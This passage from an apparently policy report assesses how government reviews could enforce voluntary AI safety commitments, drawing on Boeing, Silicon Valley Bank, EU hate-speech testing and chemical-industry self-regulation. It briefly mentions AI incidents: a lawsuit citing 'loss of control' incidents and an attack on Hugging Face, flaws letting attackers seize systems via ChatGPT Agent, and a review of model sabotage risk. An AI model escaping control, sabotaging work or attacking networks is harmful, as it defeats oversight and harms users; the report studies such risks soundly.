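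The cap gave Boeing a financial reason to improve, because the company is paid most of an aircraft's price on delivery. But Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike of about seven weeks, so the cap did not limit production until 2025. On October 17, 2025, after reviewing the production lines, the FAA raised the cap to 42. Boeing entered 2026 planning to reach 47 a month during the year, which would again need FAA approval. By comparison, the fine of about $3.1 million that the FAA proposed in September 2025 for safety violations, some of them connected with the door plug, was far less than the price of one aircraft.

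The FAA performed less well than this sequence suggests. Whitaker told a Senate committee in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands-off" before the accident and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA from outside the agency, found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving production problems at Boeing were not effective. For example, the FAA's audits were not designed to assess Boeing's production comprehensively. The inspector general made 16 recommendations.

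The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reached a similar view in June 2025. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of factory workers, and found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing address repeated problems in how workers recorded the removal of parts. The FAA had seen the problem before and accepted corrections that did not last, which is a strong reason to test a correction again months after closing the item.

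The record can't show how much the weekly meetings contributed, because the cap, the extra inspectors and the public attention came at nearly the same time. The task force could copy the meetings and the measures fairly easily, but it has nothing like the cap. The FAA could impose the cap because Boeing needs its approval to manufacture aircraft, and could relax it in small steps as the evidence improved.

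### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervisors also have strong powers and constant contact with the companies they oversee, but at Silicon Valley Bank this was not enough. The bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. In April the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of problems that management must correct. That was about three times the average for similar banks.

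Examiners had found many of the weaknesses well before the failure. In late 2021 they issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals. In August 2022 they rated its governance deficient and began preparing a formal agreement that would have required the bank to fix the problems. They had not finished the agreement when the bank collapsed seven months later.

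Barr's review gave several reasons for the delay. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors were slow to see how much more dangerous its weaknesses had become. They spent a long time gathering evidence and seeking agreement among themselves before acting. A policy shift towards lighter supervision also made staff feel they needed more proof. As a result, the bank kept receiving findings but faced few consequences while those findings remained unresolved.

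The number 31 is a little misleading, because many of the findings had no direct connection with the collapse. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bank's long-term bonds. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk but didn't issue a formal finding until late 2022. When the bank's own model showed in 2022 that it had exceeded its risk limit, managers changed the assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which lowered the measured risk without making the bonds any less exposed. A frontier developer could similarly redefine which actions its monitoring has to catch, so officials should have to approve any change to a closing test.

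The Federal Reserve could have restricted the bank's growth or imposed penalties, and the FAA used a comparable power within three weeks of the door-plug failure. But the FAA could see the damage to the aircraft, whereas the bank looked profitable for most of the time its problems were growing. Officials reviewing AI companies will often be in the Federal Reserve's position. If they wait for proof that a missing control has caused harm, they will escalate too late. They can avoid this by setting the date of the next escalation before they know how the company will behave.

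### A timetable for one overdue item

The following timetable is an illustration that the task force has not adopted. It assumes that one company has not signed a contract with an external auditor by December 31, 2026, the deadline reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | Days late | What happens | If the company fails at this point |
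|---|---|---|---|
| December 31 | 0 | Officials record the item as "missed" | The timetable starts |
| January 5 | 5 | The company explains the cause in writing | The chair telephones the chief executive |
| January 15 | 15 | Both sides agree on a corrective action plan with a new date of February 12 | Officials set the date themselves and record the refusal |
| January 29 | 29 | The company shows a draft contract covering scope and access to logs | Technical staff meet the company every week |
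| February 12 | 43 | Officials check the signed contract and speak to the auditor | The item goes to a senior meeting |
| February 19 | 50 | The chair meets the chief executive and the head of the board committee | Officials warn that they will publish on March 1 |
| March 1 | 60 | The task force publishes the failure and the company's reply | Officials review the company's public claims about audits |
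| March 15 | 74 | Officials refer any misleading claim to the FTC, and any breach of state law to the state | Departments consider audit conditions for new contracts |
| March 31 | 90 | The task force reports the failure to the president and recommends a legal duty to have an auditor | The item stays open and public |

If a company signs a suitable contract at any stage, the timetable no longer applies to it and officials provisionally close the item. On June 30 they check whether the auditor has received the promised access and delivered a first report. If not, the item reopens at the senior meeting, so the company cannot gain another six weeks by signing a contract and ignoring it.

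The early steps are short because a company that wants to comply can explain itself quickly. The task force's report to Trump is also due on February 12, so it could include the result. A late contract can wait until then, but a company that has switched off its monitoring should be called to the senior meeting within days and keep the affected models offline until an outsider has tested the repair.

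The steps in the last three rows are the hardest to carry out. The FTC decides for itself whether to bring a case, departments can add contract conditions only where procurement law allows, and Congress would have to pass a law to create the legal duty. A company that refuses to hire an auditor and makes no false claims about it could reach day 90 with no loss beyond some of its reputation.

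## What the record of AI companies shows

A review has an effect only if companies behave differently because of it. Officials therefore have to compare what a company did with what it would have done if nobody had been checking:

effect of review = conduct under review − conduct without review

Reviewers can observe whether companies keep a commitment, but not whether the review caused them to keep it. Suppose all six signatories of the accord hire an external auditor by December 31, but four had already decided to do so for their own reasons. The compliance score would be six out of six, although the review caused only two of the hires. Now suppose only three companies hire an auditor, and none of them would have done so without the review. The score would fall to three out of six, even though the review caused one more hire than in the first case.

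Companies also tend to promise what they already do or plan to do. For instance, OpenAI has had a safety and security committee of independent directors since September 2024, two years before it agreed to designate one under the accord. If that committee puts the accord on its agenda in January, OpenAI will have completed the task while changing very little.

### Scoring the White House pledges of 2023

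The most detailed measurement of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on their pledges to the Biden administration. Seven of them signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The 16 did not include Musk's xAI.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company pays outsiders to find flaws. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by December 31, 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76 per cent. The whole group settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments, so officials working from the same text would probably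 have disagreed about as often.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Five of the accord's six signatories appear in the study:

| Company | All 30 indicators | Securing model weights | Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its dangers) | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
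| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 33% | 67% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 67% | 71% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 67% | 86% |

Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators were secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

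The paper's average for this commitment is 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the score tables. According to the text, no company got full marks, so 17 per cent looks like the intended figure. The overall average rounds to 53 per cent either way.

### What a rubric of public evidence misses

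A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing publicly about it scores zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reason to say nothing, since a detailed account of its defences could help an attacker. They also acknowledge that some signatories hardly develop models, which made the promise nearly irrelevant to them. A low score therefore means that a company has not shown it kept the promise, which is weaker than evidence that it broke the promise.

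Some of the high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 passed automatically because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other practices worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

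The researchers judged the companies more strictly than the companies judged themselves. Meta believed it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models. The researchers gave no credit for this, because they took the promise to mean sharing something beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

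The study cannot establish what the pledges changed. Its automated search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so some of the credited work may predate the pledges. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market incentives, because developers want customers to know what their products can do. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

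Nobody set up a way to monitor the 2023 pledges, so the scores are useful as a rough baseline for promises made without a review. But if the same companies scored 80 per cent under the accord, the rise could also come from California's law on safety frameworks.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They all agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Each framework would set out the thresholds at which the company considered risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance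 of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields.

The Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025. The table combines the publication dates of the companies' frameworks with METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Result for the original 16 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the end of 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver |
| Published between February 3 and 10, 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
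| Published something related | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework on METR's list | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the 16 therefore met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Four more companies joined later. One of them, the start-up Magic, had published a framework in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve published policies, including one from Nvidia, another of the four. Missing the deadline matters less for companies that joined late, since the British government was still adding signatories to its page on the commitments on February 7, 2025, three days before the summit.

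Six companies published their frameworks in the last eight days of a period of about 265 days. If each had picked a day at random, the chance of all six publishing in those eight days would be less than one in a billion. Companies don't pick days at random, but the bunching is hard to explain without the deadline. This is good evidence that a public date affects when companies act, although they might have published the frameworks later without one.

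The deadline had less effect on the quality of the frameworks. xAI's draft was eight pages long and applied only to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months, by May 10, but did not publish one until August. A reviewer who recorded "framework published" in February and closed the item would have missed the delay.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company's framework also does not determine what the company must tell the public when it releases a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. It published a short card in mid-April, which critics said lacked detail, and released fuller information only at the end of that month.

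In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, TIME reported. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it was keeping its public commitments. It added that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, examine its models.

The Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments and to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks. They set no deadline for doing so after a release and did not say whether an experimental release counts. Google can therefore argue that it kept to the wording, but the critics have the better case on the purpose of the promise, because people were already using the model. A register entry requiring a safety report "on or before the first day that members of the public can use the model"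 would have prevented the argument.

Google did publish a safety report when it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. The criticism may have prompted the change, or Google may have had more time to prepare.

### Independent assessments in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*, which does not rely on any one set of promises. In July 2025 Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. By December OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. No company in either edition got above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute has strong views about how fast AI should advance, so its grades are better for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them is safe enough.

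By contrast, the average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Its team, which includes two of the researchers who scored the White House pledges, revised the questions between those years, so part of the fall may come from harder marking. Both sets of scores changed before the accord existed, so anyone comparing scores from before and after September 2026 could easily mistake a similar trend for an effect of the review.

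Other outsiders have examined evidence the public cannot see. METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was very low, but criticised parts of the company's argument. METR has since done several more reviews of this kind, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). SecureBio published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Unlike a search of a company's website, these reviews can test whether its reasoning is sound.

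The most serious assessment so far comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these allegations. They do show that a disclosure score is a poor guide to results, since OpenAI had the highest score of all 16 companies for its conduct up to 2024.

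### When a company changes the promise

A company can also improve its record by rewriting the commitment. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models. The company committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures. A rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argues that a pause by one careful developer achieves little if less careful ones carry on.

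If a developer with this policy had trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards while a rival was close behind, it would have been breaking its promise in January 2026 but keeping it in March, even though the model and the danger were the same.

Smaller changes can have the same effect. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that stricter protections for a new model had to meet, so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. About a week later, the company announced that the protections were in place. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute. OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

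A company can have good reasons to revise a safety commitment. Anthropic's new policy added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, and a promise that a company can keep may be more useful than one it would abandon under pressure. Punishing every change would also discourage companies from making ambitious promises. Officials still need to see what changed, so the register should keep every version of a promise with its dates. It should also add a "withdrawn" verdict, so that dropped promises are not left out of the count or recorded as met.

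Officials should also check a revised policy against the company's other promises. By signing the Seoul commitments, Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy of continuing when a rival is close. Because the company sets the thresholds itself, it has some room to argue that the two are compatible, and a senior official could reasonably ask it to explain how.

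### Did a government meeting ever lead to a correction?

Officials and companies both have reasons to claim that a meeting worked, so a change that follows one needs a grade.

| Grade | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Coincidence | The change came after the contact, but an earlier plan or another cause explains it |
| Plausible influence | Officials raised the matter and the company then acted, but it was under other pressures too |
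| Demonstrated effect | Records show the fault, the officials' request and the repair, and no other cause explains the timing |

The best-documented correction followed testing by government technical staff. In 2025 the government's testing centre, CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The centre's parent agency, NIST, also described the joint work publicly. The case shows that government testing led to a specific repair, but no senior official had to follow up repeatedly to get it.

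Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the night of the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. This also counts as a demonstrated effect, because neither side disputed that a legal order was the cause. The accord's task force cannot issue such orders.

Nvidia's case is less certain. The Commerce Department says that in May 2025 it asked the company for documents about sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*. The timing suggests that the request may have prompted the listing, but Nvidia may already have had concerns of its own, and Engadget gives no explanation from the company. The case also involved export law, not a voluntary promise.

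One possible case of correction has no grade because the evidence is incomplete. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to its Mythos model. The report does not cover what Anthropic did next, and an official's objection counts as a correction only if the company changes something.

The task force did not bring about the access that Anthropic gave METR. Anthropic announced the access on October 15, the day the task force first met officially, but the timing was a coincidence. The company had pledged a month earlier to bring in evaluators, and six METR staff could not have received laptops and office space because of a meeting held that same day. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks with evaluators. That followed Reuters' story about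 the company's demands for control over publication, so embarrassment may have played a part.

The accord, rather than any meeting, may have influenced OpenAI, which cited it when announcing its four outside assessors in November. ITPro interprets this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, which is more than the company said. Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the accord existed, and the company was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The evidence supports no more than plausible influence, probably more on the timing than on the decision itself.

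None of these six cases shows that repeated senior meetings led a company to correct a stated commitment. The two demonstrated effects came from a technical test and a legal order. In both, the government told the company exactly what was wrong or what to stop.

### The accord in early December 2026

The first deadlines under the accord are still ahead, so by December 4 no company had either met or missed one. The announcements that bear most directly on its promise of an external auditor came before the first review meeting:

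| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive pledges embedded evaluators, and Altman promises to match him |
| September 18 | Anthropic announces its partnership with Accenture |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the accord |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces METR's access |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces four assessors |
| December 3 | The task force and the companies set the first deadlines |

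The December meeting cannot have caused any of these. Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership eleven days before signing the accord, so the partnership cannot be a result of the accord either. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which suggests Anthropic had plans of its own.

OpenAI's assessor programme shows how a company that has made two promises can choose to meet the easier one. Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI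 replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to thezvi, the programme plausibly satisfies the accord, and OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. A review that covered only the accord could mark the item as met without checking the stronger promise.

Officials could also easily miscount Nvidia's new board committee as action on the accord. The committee has three directors, will meet at least quarterly, and oversees compliance with export controls. Nothing in Engadget's report connects it with the accord or with the behaviour of AI models. Nvidia set it up after Jensen Huang, who had signed the accord for the company, resigned as chief executive. His interim successor, Colette Kress, is now responsible for a promise she did not sign, so officials should ask her to confirm it before January.

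CNA's report on the December 3 meeting quotes the White House on what the companies will do and by when, but not on anything they had finished. Forming a team and hiring an auditor remain promises until a company provides the team members' names and the auditor's contract.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised outside evaluators before they signed the accord, so what they do by the deadlines will be the weakest evidence of its effect. A new auditor at Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX would be stronger evidence, unless the company had already planned to hire one. The task force can check by asking each company, before December 31, for any budget or board paper from before September 29 that mentions an external auditor. If a company had already budgeted for an auditor, officials should not credit the review with the hire.

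## What studies of other industries show

The AI record is too short to show whether repeated reviews change what companies do. Companies in other industries have made voluntary promises for decades, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare them with companies that made none, or compare one period with another. A government review usually combines measurement of a company's progress, checks by outsiders, the threat of legal action, and contact with senior people, each of which could affect the company. Other industries have tried these in different combinations, which gives some idea of how much each one matters.

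### Test notices under the European hate speech code

The closest match to the accord is a voluntary code that Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and Google's YouTube signed with the European Commission, the EU's executive, on May 31, 2016. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to take posts down where necessary.

The Commission used outside organisations to check the companies' progress rather than relying on the companies' own reports. In each monitoring round, these organisations spent about six weeks looking for posts they considered illegal under national law. They reported the posts to the platforms, then recorded how quickly each platform responded and whether it removed the post. In the first round, 12 organisations in nine countries sent 600 notices (European Commission, 2016). In the seventh, 36 organisations in 21 countries sent 3,634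 (European Commission, *Countering illegal hate speech online*, 2022).

| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed, all platforms | Removed by Facebook | Removed by YouTube | Removed by Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| January 2018 | 81% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
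| June 2020 | 90% | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credits the code with helping to achieve the early rise. The companies also reported changes behind the rise. Facebook said it had about 15,000 people reviewing content worldwide, and YouTube said its network of trusted organisations that report hate speech had grown from 10 to 46 members.

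The companies also faced pressure from outside the code. Justice ministers discussed the first results in December 2016, and the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned that the companies would have to move quickly to show that a voluntary approach could work. In March 2017, around the time the second round began, the German government proposed fines of up to 50 million euros for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts. The companies may have been responding to the test notices, the ministers or the German bill, and it is impossible to tell which from the averages.

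Some of the rise may also come from the way the Commission counted. The 40 per cent in the first round referred to responses that arrived within 24 hours, while later rounds counted notices that the company had assessed in that time. The mix of organisations and countries changed too. YouTube's removal rate rose from 59 to 90 per cent between the last two rounds, far too large a change to be chance with several hundred notices. YouTube may have improved sharply, or the organisations may have sent it clearer cases.

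After 2020, the share of notices reviewed within a day fell by 26 percentage points in two rounds, although the Commission kept the same method and went on publishing each company's results. Its press release, the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), called this a "slowdown in progress", which understated the decline. The last tests ended in May 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, so his takeover cannot explain the fall. One possible explanation is that companies had less reason to follow the code once doing so could no longer prevent legislation. The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act, a binding law on online platforms, in December 2020.

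Even after this decline, the companies met the code's target. They had promised to review "the majority" of notices within 24 hours, and Twitter's 54 per cent was a majority. A fixed target low enough for every company to meet can therefore hide a large decline in performance. When officials review an AI company's monitoring tests, they should also compare each result with the company's previous best and ask the company to explain any result that falls below it.

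In the last round, the platforms' removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for posts reported through special channels for trusted organisations than for posts reported through the channels open to everyone. A year earlier the gap had been about 14 points. The comparison is imperfect, because organisations often used the special channels to resend notices that the platforms had ignored. But it suggests that companies treat known testers better than strangers, so an AI company's auditor should sometimes test without identifying itself.

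Facebook disagreed with the outside organisations about 15.5 per cent of the posts they reported. It left about 31 per cent of the reported posts online, so if it left up every post it disputed, disagreement explains about half of its apparent failures. Some of the reports were probably wrong, so 100 per cent removal was never the right goal.

None of this measures whether Europeans saw less hate speech. The Commission's 2019 note cites one study that followed about 175 prolific "haters" on Twitter, whose hateful tweets fell from 60,000 in 2016 to 7,400. If the researchers picked these people because they were unusually active in 2016, many would have posted less hate anyway, and others may have moved to different websites.

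A revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act on January 20, 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025). The companies now commit to letting a network of non-profit and public bodies, called Monitoring Reporters, test them (Lacourt, *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, 2025). They also aim to review at least 67 per cent of these bodies' notices within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *EU updates codes of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter would all have missed that target in 2022. The act also requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly independent audits, which cover their commitments under such codes. After nearly nine years, the Commission kept the outside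 tests, raised the target and attached both to a law.

### England's Responsibility Deal

England tried an arrangement with more ministerial involvement and much weaker checks. The Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011, and by April 2015, 781 companies and other organisations had signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Ministers chaired the scheme's senior oversight group, whose members came from business, charities, public health bodies and local government. Each organisation wrote a plan for keeping its pledges and was supposed to report its progress every spring.

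Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, tried to work out how much of this activity the Deal had caused. They read what organisations had said they would do under six of the eight food pledges. Two people separately judged whether each action looked like a response to the Deal or something the company would have done anyway, and a third settled disagreements. The department funded the research but had no say in its design or conclusions.

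The plans listed 312 actions:

| Judgement | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably caused by the Deal | 82 | 26% |
| Possibly caused by the Deal | 116 | 37% |
| Already finished or under way | 114 | 37% |

The Deal may therefore have prompted anything from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds of the actions. Its results were worst for salt, where nearly half of those who signed the pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers did not think the Deal had motivated any of them to do so. The researchers based their judgements on companies' plans, some of them vague. This could understate the Deal's effect, because a company might have written "we are continuing to reduce salt" about work it would otherwise have dropped. On the other hand, the researchers took the plans at face value, which would tend to overstate the effect.

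Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the Deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation and told Just Food that "a huge amount" had been done. This does not necessarily contradict Knai and colleagues, who asked how much would have happened without the Deal.

Finding out whether companies had kept their pledges was harder still. When an organisation filed its 2014 report, the website overwrote the one from 2013. The questions on the calorie pledge were optional, and only one organisation supplied the before-and-after comparison that the form suggested. Knai and colleagues concluded that the reports were too patchy to show whether companies were meeting their targets. Officials could not tell which companies had kept their pledges, even with regular contact, a public list of promises and an annual reporting date.

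### Salt before and after 2011

The Deal also replaced an earlier programme on salt, so results before and after the change can be compared. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, an independent public body, had run a campaign to cut how much salt people ate. In 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food and gave manufacturers until 2010 to meet them. Joining was voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies did too little.

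According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the agency checked progress by keeping a databank of salt levels in processed foods and by measuring people's salt intake through national surveys that collected 24-hour urine samples. The salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57 per cent between 2004 and 2011.

Under the Deal, the agency's existing targets for 2012 stayed in place at first, but the food industry helped to set the later ones, and companies reported their own progress to the department. Researchers who later analysed the urine surveys found that salt intake kept falling, but more slowly:

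| Average yearly fall in salt eaten per day | 2003 to 2010 | 2011 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 grams | 0.11 grams |
| Women | 0.12 grams | 0.07 grams |

The researchers used an interrupted time series: they fitted a trend to the years before the change and tested whether the trend differed afterwards. They fed the difference into a simulation of the population's health, which suggested that the slower fall had led to about 9,900 additional cases of heart disease and stroke in England between 2011 and 2018. The figure dropped to 6,100 when they assumed that the earlier decline would have levelled off by itself.

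That assumption matters because the first cuts in salt are the easiest. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that progress had stalled because many people find unsalted food unpalatable. The only surveys after the change were in 2011 and 2014, and each survey sampled different people. The study is good evidence that progress slowed, but weaker evidence that the Deal caused the slowdown.

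Still, the case is relevant to anyone designing a senior review. The switch brought companies and ministers into a closer partnership but weakened both the independent checking of companies and the threat of legislation. Progress did not hold steady afterwards, which suggests that regular contact with ministers did not make up for these losses. However, several things changed at once, and the evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

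### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies started their own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required all of its roughly 180 members to join. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and that each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment of the company's progress.

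The codes specified what members had to do but let them decide how much to achieve. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" in waste but set no amount, so a company could arguably meet it by using less paper in its offices. Members' self-assessments did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for poor performance.

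The association held meetings of chief executives at which a company that had fallen behind might have to admit it in front of its peers, and it considered this embarrassment its most effective form of pressure. Responsible Care is therefore a fairly good test of what regular contact between senior people can achieve when the evidence is self-reported and nobody imposes penalties, though the participants were business leaders rather than government officials.

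The programme seems to have done very little to reduce pollution. King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. But members may have differed from the rest in other ways. If their plants were dirtier and harder to clean, for example, they would have looked worse even if the programme was helping them. King and Lenox also looked at how plants changed as they moved in or out of the programme, and found no reliable effect. Few plants moved, so this test might have missed a real improvement.

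Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the problem differently, using records from 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. A company joins as a whole, but each plant has its own pollution level. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might make its owner more likely to join without directly affecting the owner's other plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant also becomes cleaner, the programme is probably responsible. This method assumes that engineers in Louisiana don't borrow cleaner equipment designs from New Jersey, which the researchers tested.

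During the 1990s, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8 per cent a year at plants owned by the programme's members and 2.6 per cent at others. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants, the members' advantage disappeared. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised this measure of pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, more than the average plant cut in a year. The number of employees is only a rough guide to a plant's output, but the result also held for several other measures.

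The same two economists reached a more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion seriously harms the company itself through damage, injuries and lost production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. Companies therefore already want to prevent explosions, and sharing safety advice helps them do so. If the same is true of AI, voluntary reviews should work better for failures that embarrass or damage the developer, such as an agent breaking into a customer's network, than for risks that fall mostly on everyone else.

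### When companies follow through on self-policing

The United States also lets companies police themselves under laws that the government can enforce. An Environmental Protection Agency policy from the mid-1990s lets the agency reduce or waive penalties for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. Some companies that commit to self-policing improve their behaviour, while others receive the leniency without changing.

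Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used 1993–2003 records of industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act to study which companies kept their commitments to police themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators were already watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

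The finding about threats seems to conflict with the enforcement pyramid, which depends on companies knowing that regulators can get tougher. Threats may lead managers to treat a promise as a formality and do the minimum needed to make the threat go away. Or regulators may threaten the companies that are least willing to change, in which case the threats reflect that reluctance rather than cause it. Short and Toffel adjusted for differences between companies, but they could not assign threats at random.

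On either reading, surveillance mattered, and the companies in the study faced inspectors with legal powers throughout. The accord's signatories made their promises without an announced penalty, which on this evidence may be no bad thing, but they face much less surveillance than an American factory does. The result is not evidence against a published timetable for escalation, because Short and Toffel studied threats that companies faced when they made a commitment, and a timetable sets out what happens after a company has missed one.

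### More attention for banks, more inspections for factories

Two studies tested whether a company behaves better when officials spend more time on it, and their findings differ.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of supervision for a reason unrelated to how risky they were. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 regional districts, and records of supervisors' hours show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention. A bank that ranks near the top in a district of small banks may therefore get more supervision than a bank of the same size in a district of larger ones.

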